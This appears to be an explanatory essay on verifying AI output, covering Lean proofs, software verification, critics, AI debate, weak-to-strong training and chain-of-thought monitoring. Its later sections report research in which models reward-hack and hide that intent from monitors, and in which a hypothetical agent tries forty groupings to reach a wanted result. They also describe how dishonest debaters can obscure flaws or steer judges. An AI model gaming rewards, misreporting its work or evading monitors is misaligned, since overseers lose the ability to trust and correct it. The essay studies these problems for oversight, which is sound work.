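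Writing a proof in Lean can also show exactly where it fails. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a sixty-page paper on 3 × 3 magic squares, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same total. He claimed that no such square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof but didn't look for the error, and suggested that Fukui use AI agents to write it in Lean. One step relied on a confusion between two properties of polynomials. The polynomial *t*² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but its value can be a square, such as 1 when *t* = 0. To make the rest of the proof work, Fukui had to state the missing claim as an assumption. Lean then confirmed that his theorem follows from this assumption. Anyone who wants to complete the proof can now work on that claim without reading all sixty pages.

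### Proofs about software

A program is also a formal object, so people can prove things about how it behaves. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. These tests can only try some of the possible inputs. According to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), the verification project automatically turned the existing tests into formal statements about all inputs up to a size limit. Claude then proved these statements in Rocq, another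 proof assistant. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so a compiler bug could not invalidate them.

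The proofs don't cover library code that none of the 239 test programs reaches, and a larger input could still crash the code that the programs do reach. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. For another type, the compiler would produce different instructions, which would need their own proof. Most importantly, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, a decompression library that always returned an empty file could pass. To rule that out, someone has to state what the right output is. Claude did prove a stronger result for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, by showing that it follows a published standard.

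Testing still finds bugs that proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Testing found two bugs, one of which could make the program stop working. None of the agents' proofs ruled it out. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that lean-zip needs to run. The proofs rested on the assumption that the runtime was correct.

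Claude could probably prove that parts of Bun never crash. Proving that Bun is fully compatible with Node.js would be much harder, because someone would first have to write a formal description of everything Node.js does, and other people would have to review it. In the hospital case, a proof could show that the agent's code calculates the 12% correctly from a given table, but not that the table is accurate.

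### Whether an unreadable proof is worth having

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading its proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using its ideas elsewhere. Long, mechanical proofs never go through this process. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the same argument to OpenAI's 722 papers.

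Their best argument is that mathematicians discover wrong definitions by reading proofs. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler claimed that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Euler had assumed that a solid has no holes or hollows, and mathematicians needed about a hundred years of counterexamples and arguments to find a precise definition. A computer could have checked a proof based on a bad definition without revealing any of this, and if nobody had read the proof, mathematicians would have lacked the argument that leads to a better definition.

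DeMillo and Lipton also argue that with AI, proofs take almost no effort to produce, while people's time for reading them is as limited as ever. They say a company that releases hundreds of papers at once is asking mathematicians to drop their own research and sort through its output. They suggest that the company instead pick one interesting result and send someone to present it and answer questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. They add that even if a machine-checked proof is perfect, a reader learns only that the theorem is true, and gets no new technique or idea to use on another problem.

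De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that although mathematicians often rely on each other's results, any of them can in principle check a proof they understand without taking anyone's word for it. If nobody can follow a proof, believing it means trusting software and the people who ran it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician who does believe Lean-verified results, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this is "basically an appeal to authority".

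Long before AI, mathematicians accepted some proofs that no single person had read, such as the original classification of finite simple groups. But *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) points out that somebody understands each part of that proof, whereas nobody had yet understood any part of a machine certificate from September 2026 just by reading it.

Fukui replies that correctness and understanding are separate, and that journals only seemed to combine them because the same referees judged both. Referees also judged whether a paper proved what it claimed and whether the result mattered. Lean can take over the check for correctness and leave the other judgements to people. Fukui calls the missing explanation an "understanding debt". Mathematicians still have to supply it, because they can't apply an idea to new problems until someone understands it.

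The record of human checking supports him. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack identical balls. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in formal language. The project finished in 2014 and confirmed the proof. Vladimir Voevodsky, another leading mathematician, discovered that one of his important papers relied on a false result years after he published it. Readers had missed the error because they rarely check the hard technical arguments of an author they trust. De Toffoli and Duede themselves accept that mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

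DeMillo and Lipton are right that formal checking still depends on trust, and they cite the 2026 kernel bugs as evidence. But once developers fix a kernel, anyone can rerun old proofs to find out whether any depended on the bug, which nobody can do with fifty years of referees' reports. DeMillo and Lipton's point about definitions is stronger, because checking cannot settle whether a definition captures what people meant.

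The claim that an unreadable proof is practically useless goes too far. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is guaranteed to give the right answer only if a general form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's code also proves that general form, so people can now rely on the test without understanding any part of the proof. People who want to solve the next problem in number theory have gained much less. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

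An unreadable proof may later become readable. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that AI systems could search for shorter versions of their proofs by reusing known results and removing repetition. The rewrite of the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines shows how much can be removed, although a short proof can still be hard to understand. Three days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the original, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a version that people can read.

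## Using other AI systems to find the errors

Nobody can write "the drug caused the fall in readmissions" as a theorem in Lean, so the hospital still has to judge an argument that its managers can't follow. Another AI system can help by criticising the report, splitting it into questions that a person can answer, or arguing against it in front of a judge. Developers can also train the system to write reports that a weaker checker can follow.

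### Critics

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another system's work. The reviewer gives it the task, the output and the evidence, and asks it to identify specific faults, where each one is and how to confirm it. For the hospital report, the confirmation could be a list of patients the analysis counted twice. A person or a program then confirms each fault before anyone acts on it.

A critic's flags have to be easy to check, because most of them may be wrong. Suppose a report has 1,000 passages, of which 10 contain a mistake, and the critic flags 80% of the mistaken passages and 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 8 real mistakes and about 50 sound passages, so about six in seven flags are false alarms. A reviewer who has to think hard about each flag will be tempted to stop reading them.

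In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone.

Developers can add a second critic to discourage the first from raising false alarms. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. Asking a model to correct its own answer is less dependable. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have not reliably shown this to work on general tasks when the model has only its own feedback.

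A critic suits work in which faults are hard to find but easy to confirm. A critic's failure to find a fault is weaker evidence than a confirmed fault, partly because similar models tend to miss the same mistakes. A critic also can't examine what the output leaves out. The hospital agent's report mentions only one of the agent's forty groupings, so the hospital should give the critic the full record of what the agent ran.

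### Splitting a claim into questions a person can answer

A hospital manager may not be able to tell whether the 12% figure is right, but can answer smaller questions about it. Does the table include every discharge from the five years? Does "readmission" mean the same thing at every hospital in the group? Were the patients on the new drug as old and as ill as the others? A model can keep splitting each question until someone can answer it by looking at a few records. It can then combine the answers. The FActScore method does something similar for written text. It breaks the text into single facts and checks each one against a source.

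In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed using this approach to train models, a method they called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer in one step. The improved model can handle bigger parts, so the next round can start with a harder question.

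Small errors in judging steps accumulate over a long argument. If a person judges each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging 20 steps correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reviewer who rejects an argument whenever any step looks wrong would therefore reject nearly two-thirds of sound 20-step arguments. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

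Splitting works best when the parts barely depend on each other, as in an audit against a list of rules. It works badly when every part is true but together they don't support the conclusion. Every number in the hospital report could be correct, but the comparison could still be unfair because the new drug went mostly to younger patients.

### Training a model to write checkable work

A model trained only to get the right answer has no reason to make its working clear. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change this with a *prover-verifier game*, using school mathematics problems with known answers:

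1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly.
3. They also trained the prover in a "sneaky" role, with rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.
4. They retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

The sneaky role exposes weaknesses in the verifier before anyone relies on it. Zhang and colleagues report that the training also made solutions easier to check for people with little time. But a model trained only for correct answers solved more of the problems.

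Only a developer can use this method, and it requires many problems with known answers. Developers hope that the system will also write clearly on problems without known answers, but this is a distribution shift of the kind that has caused many other systems to fail.

Noga Amit and colleagues train models to give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed verifier, a program written by a person. The verifier must reject nearly every false claim, whatever the model does. This removes the risk that the verifier has unknown weaknesses, but it only works if someone can write the program.

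### Why a debate might help a weak judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who could not have found the answer alone decides who won. The debaters are meant to narrow a long claim to one disputed step that the judge can settle.

Suppose one model gives 51,300 as the sum of 1,024 numbers in a hospital's accounts, and a second model marks that total as wrong. A judge has time to look up only one of the numbers.

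1. Alice gives a total for the first 512 numbers and a total for the last 512. The judge checks that they add up to 51,300.
2. Bob chooses the half whose total he disputes.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob chooses again.
4. After ten halvings, one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

Suppose the true total is 51,200. Two correct subtotals would add up to 51,200, so at least one of Alice's must be false. The same is true each time she splits a false subtotal. If Bob has worked out the correct subtotals, he can trace the error to a single number, where Alice has to claim, say, that the 417th number is 153 and the judge sees that it is 53. If Alice's total is right, she can give correct subtotals every time, so there is no error for Bob to find.

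The judge does ten additions and looks up one number. If only one number is in dispute, looking up ten at random would find it about 1% of the time.

This works only if one debater knows the right subtotals and tries to win. If Alice and Bob have made the same mistake, neither will point it out to the judge. The judge also has to get the final step right, which is easy when checking a number in a ledger but harder when deciding whether two groups of patients were equally ill.

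### What debate can do in theory

Irving and colleagues expressed the potential of debate in terms of computational complexity. Computer scientists treat a problem as feasible if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*³. A judge limited to feasible work can also check a certificate for a harder problem. Debate extends this to claims that nobody can certify with a single message. For a problem *x* and a proposed answer *y*, the proposer can win if

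∃*c*₁ ∀*c*₂ ∃*c*₃ ∀*c*₄ … the judge accepts (*x*, *y*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, …)

In words, the first debater can make an opening statement *c*₁ such that, whatever the opponent replies (*c*₂), the first debater has a further statement *c*₃, and so on, until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, debates can settle exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a feasible amount of memory, but may need an extremely long time. They include working out who wins from a given position in many board games.

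The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. They construct problems that opposed debaters can never learn to answer, although cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. They also think an AI system's main advantage over people is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people have not learned than computing power, and the PSPACE result doesn't cover that knowledge.

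In debate, a judge who is only occasionally wrong could teach a model many wrong answers. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, a good method makes about one extra mistake for each wrong label, plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues show that debate has no such general guarantee. On some problems, a learner that would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong.

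### Experiments with real judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate with a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two opposing debaters chose them.

Later researchers used difficult questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge saw only the quotations and arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, with people or weaker models as judges.

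| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with a single adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 60% with neither the story nor any arguments |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Weaker models | 76% | 48% with neither the story nor any arguments |

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used only AI judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser. They also did better with debate than with no help on the reading tasks, where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, where everyone saw the same question, debate had mixed results compared with no help. So there is decent evidence that debate helps a judge learn facts it cannot see,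 but much less that it helps a judge follow reasoning that is too hard for it.

Comparing debate with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it otherwise would. These experiments assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time. A real adviser is usually right more often than that. But when Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the errors people made with a single adviser in the 2023 experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have brought up.

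More recently, Zhang and colleagues used a model as the questioner, having it challenge another model's answers to two sets of very hard questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its defences. No people took part, so these results don't show how well a person would do with the same help.

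### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute about the accounts, Bob could find Alice's error. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a harder case, now called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a flaw, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime because no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Bob runs a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a divisor. He asks Alice to defend her claim. She splits the range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. If there is only one divisor in the range, he has to guess the correct half about 1,000 times in a row to reach it. He will almost certainly end up at a number that doesn't divide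 Alice's, and the judge will decide that his objection was unfounded.

Alice doesn't need to know where the divisor is either. The judge could also run the quick test in this case, but there may be no such test for an argument about a drug or an economic policy.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published two replies. Their *doubly-efficient debate* (2024) lets an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computing, but only for a limited class of problems. In their *prover-estimator debate* (2025), Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability that each part is true. Alice must then show that one of his probabilities is wrong. Bob can therefore express doubt about the argument as a whole without saying where the flaw is. The method works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in judging its parts would not change the conclusion.

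In 2026, Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. She lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false examples. If Bob picks one at random, he has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one. After ten independent picks, the chance that he has missed them all is below 6%.

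If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single false example would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile. Alice therefore has to give arguments that still hold if they contain a few mistakes.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ, calculated from how the parts combine. Bob can always choose parts so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. For 66 papers out of 99, ρ is about 4. Alice must then defend that part by splitting it again. If the debate goes *d* levels deep, Bob's chance of following an error to the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of exposing the error at least once. Checking every claim at the third level would mean checking 99³, or about 970,000, claims.

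The protocol has better guarantees than the earlier prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not only on average. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in a complicated way, which makes it harder to train models to find it.

In the prime number case, the protocol makes Alice lose, but it would also make her lose with the same argument about a number that really was prime. Her argument is fragile because one divisor anywhere in the range would overturn it. Li and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of an argument that needs many uncertain judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That is sensible for a report on a drug, but it would rule out most mathematics, where a single bad step ruins a proof. Mathematicians can use Lean to check their proofs instead.

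Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from the verdicts people give when asked. Handling more fragile arguments would require some information about how people reach those verdicts, such as which questions a person answers reliably.

### When neither debater is honest

A debate needs one truthful side, and a company that doesn't trust its model may not trust a second copy either. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by questioning a single model and rewinding it after each question. Once the model has settled on its full working, the verifier saves the model's state, asks one question about that working, restores the saved state, and asks another. The model has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them.

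Like Li and colleagues' protocol, this method requires a result that would still hold if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. A modest random sample will then probably expose a false result, as with the hospital's discharge notes. Guan and colleagues tested the method on calculations that used up to 67 million judgements from a digit-recognising program. The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements to check a result, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false one. However, the task was artificial, and the judge was a program. The guarantee also fails if the model can save notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, as an agent with access to files or the internet could.

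### Steering a judge with true statements

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater usually has many ways to win, because it can choose which true facts to present, how to frame them and in what order. In a debate about the hospital's new drug, one side could win with accurate examples that also make a rival company's product look dangerous. The judge would reach the right verdict on the drug but also form a worse opinion of the rival, which nobody had challenged.

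Holland and colleagues analyse this in doubly-efficient debate. Alice goes through a long calculation and, at each step, reports the probability that the result is 1. Bob can stop her and dispute a probability, and the judge then samples that step many times to check it. Because the judge has to allow for small errors, Alice can shift each report slightly without losing. The information she can pass on through these shifts grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shifts' size. If she makes the shifts a tenth as large, she needs a hundred times as many steps to convey the same amount, which a long debate may provide.

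As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also look for small discrepancies that persist over many steps. This makes more work for the judge and limits only this kind of shading. The analysis is mathematical and doesn't show that current models shade in this way. But it gives a reviewer a reason to ignore anything in a debate that bears on a different decision, unless someone has argued the other side of that too. This risk is separate from the risk that models learn to persuade people of false answers.

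### How well AI judges assess research

Using a model as the judge would make all these methods much cheaper. AI judges often agree with people, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that they favour some answers because of position or length, or because they wrote those answers themselves. A reviewer can reduce the effect of position by asking the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders.

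Bad taste is harder to correct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. No answer key exists, so the paper uses the opinions of experienced researchers. For each research question, four researchers scored a set of AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one pair's preferences matched the other's only 53% of the time. Afterward, the researchers' high-confidence preferences matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only high-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 comparisons. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these.

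The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. A coin tossed 92 times would land on heads 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so even this result is only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks. Almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance, and with so few comparisons the test can't reliably rank the models.

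The comparison with people isn't quite fair. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked through their disagreements and the models had not. One of *TASTE*'s creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted that question.

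Still, most models could barely do better than guess, even on the clearest cases, with the doubtful ones removed. The hospital could reasonably ask a model whether the agent's code counts readmissions correctly, but it should give very little weight to the model's opinion on whether this was the right study to run.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

If every available judge is weaker than the system, developers may have to train the system on judgements that are sometimes wrong. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this *weak-to-strong* problem by training a large model on labels from a much smaller one, mistakes included. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the large model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same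 student with correct labels 90%, the result is 0.5. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it did more than imitate its teacher. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude, searching for better methods on a chat dataset, raised the score to 0.97 from the 0.23 that human tuning had achieved. This took 800 hours of AI research and cost about $18,000. But calculating the score requires correct labels, and after so long a search, some of the gain may be specific to that dataset. Large models may also copy people's mistakes more readily than a small model's. If doctors consistently misjudge one kind of patient, a model trained on their labels could learn to do the same, and the hospital would have no correct labels with which to detect the error.

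## Reading the reasoning a model writes down

Without correct labels, the hospital can't measure how often its agent is wrong, but it may be able to read how the agent reached a particular answer. Today's leading models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The agent's chain of thought might run to thousands of words and mention all forty groupings it tried, and anyone who read that passage would stop believing the 12%.

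### Why hard tasks put reasoning into text

A language model produces each fragment of text by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each able to do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 500 steps that each need the previous step's result. The network can't finish in a single pass unless it has learned a shortcut. But whatever it writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, so it can do some of the steps, write down the result and continue from there. The text then serves as working memory that an overseer can read.

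The model only has to write down what it can't work out in one pass. The hospital's agent might need pages of text to plan its statistics, yet decide in a single pass to leave out patients over 80. It could then write a respectable reason that played no part in the decision, or no reason at all. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that training shapes the text to help produce a high-scoring answer, so the text may omit details that matter only to someone checking for misbehaviour.

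On an easy question, a model may work out its answer internally and then write a justification for it. Some researchers blame monitoring failures on this, and argue that written reasoning becomes reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests that argument on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. It defines several levels of necessity and reports monitoring failures at three of them. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to be useful on a hard task, but monitoring it can still fail.

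### Faithful text and useful text

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. It is *monitorable* to the extent that an overseer can use it to tell what the system is doing, especially whether the system is misbehaving. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also counts a system's actions and outputs towards its monitorability.

Suppose the hospital's agent writes that the manager seems to want a reduction, so it will try groupings until it finds one, and then gives a muddled account of its statistics. The account isn't faithful, but the hospital has learned what it most needed to know. An accurate account in a private shorthand would be faithful but useless to anyone who couldn't read it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this second point. For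 monitoring to work, the text must carry information about the output, and the monitor must be able to extract it.

Faithfulness and monitorability can change separately. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to write less of it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured faithfulness by how well the text helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Faithfulness mostly fell after this training, but the models acknowledged things that had biased their answers about as often as before. Where monitorability did fall, it fell further the more training had shortened the reasoning.

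### Who reads the text, and how to score them

People can't read thousands of words for every task an agent does, so another AI model usually reads the reasoning instead. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one leading model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The monitor needs the original instructions and a specific question, because "Is anything wrong here?" encourages vague suspicion. The hospital could ask the monitor whether the agent chose its method after seeing the results, ran analyses that it didn't report, or changed any data. It should also ask the monitor to quote the passage behind each flag, so that a person can read it alongside the matching entry in the agent's log.

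To score a monitor, researchers need cases in which they know whether the system misbehaved. They measure the share of bad cases the monitor flags and the share of good cases it leaves alone, and often multiply the two. A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and leaves 95% of good ones alone scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

### The planted hint

It is hard to know what influenced a model's answer, so researchers change the input. They ask the model the same multiple-choice question many times, with and without a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The monitor then reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer.

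Suppose the model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and 70% with it. The model would have picked B anyway in some of the hinted runs, so it would be unfair to expect the monitor to flag every B answer. The hint accounts for (70 − 20)/70, or about 71%, of the B answers in hinted runs. If the monitor flags half of the B answers in those runs, its adjusted hit rate is 0.5/0.71, or about 0.70. Suppose it also correctly avoids flagging 95% of the hinted runs that didn't end in B and 90% of the runs without a hint. The final score is the adjusted hit rate times the geometric mean of those two figures, or 0.70 × √(0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.65.

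OpenAI uses tests of this kind on its own models. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets, the scoring code, and a way to filter out questions on which random variation obscures the effect of the hint.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out a weakness of testing monitors with planted hints. A model that uses a hint often mentions it, so a monitor can do well just by noticing that the hint, such as a reference to a Stanford professor, appears in both the question and the reasoning. In real work, whatever distorts an answer may not appear in the input.

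### What happened when training penalised bad reasoning

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that a monitor given a model's chain of thought detected reward hacking on realistic programming tasks far more accurately than one given only the model's actions.

They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, so a model lost points when its reasoning revealed a hack. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the agents still hacked at a significant rate, but their reasoning no longer showed that they intended to.

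Suppose, for example, that a hack always earns one point, an honest attempt at a hard task earns one point 30% of the time, and the monitor takes away one point whenever the written reasoning mentions a hack. Hacking openly then earns nothing, working honestly earns 0.3 points on average, and hacking without writing about it earns a full point, so training favours the hidden hack.

Developers should keep the monitor's verdict on the reasoning out of the training reward. When the monitor finds a hack, they should fix the task or the reward that encouraged it. They give up a quick way to improve behaviour, but keep a monitor that still works. Reviewers can also undermine the monitor without training anything, by rerunning a task until the monitor finds nothing. If an agent cheats every time and the monitor catches 80% of its cheating, a hospital that does this will accept a run in which the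 agent cheated after five runs on average.

Keeping the monitor out of training doesn't fully protect the written reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only on final outputs can also obscure it. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces both.

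Developers can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear drop in their monitorability, though it couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. A small amount of accidental grading probably doesn't ruin monitorability, but nobody knows how much grading would.

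### Flawed rewards that leave no trace in the text

Yan and Hewitt studied rewards that are slightly or badly wrong, a more common problem than training against a monitor. They trained pairs of models on identical prompts. In each pair, one model's reward matched the instructions and the other's contradicted them.

In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the model wrote programs, and the flawed reward went to those that passed some of the tests but not all.

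The models with flawed rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, some answers ran to three times the limit even though the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it. The monitor did worst on the comparison task, where it scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the planted-hint scale. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that training changes what a model does, while the model still reasons mostly about what its prompt says.

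These rewards were far more perverse than most real ones, and the models were small enough for a university team to train, so 18% isn't an estimate for commercial systems. But a milder flaw, like the one behind OpenAI's goblins, could also go unmentioned in a model's reasoning.

### Where monitoring stands in late 2026

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper that called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The evidence since then supports calling it both new and fragile.

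OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. The best model complied 15.4% of the time, and the worst 0.1%. This is good news for people who check models' reasoning, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked probably can't keep a plan out either.

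By November the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and equals *e* raised to the average error. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of that stage, so ordinary progress there also makes models better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes to a network's design have the same effect.

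Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. In March, OpenAI had seen reinforcement learning reduce one small model's control more than tenfold, so whether control rises or falls evidently depends on the training. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect because a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. It still expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

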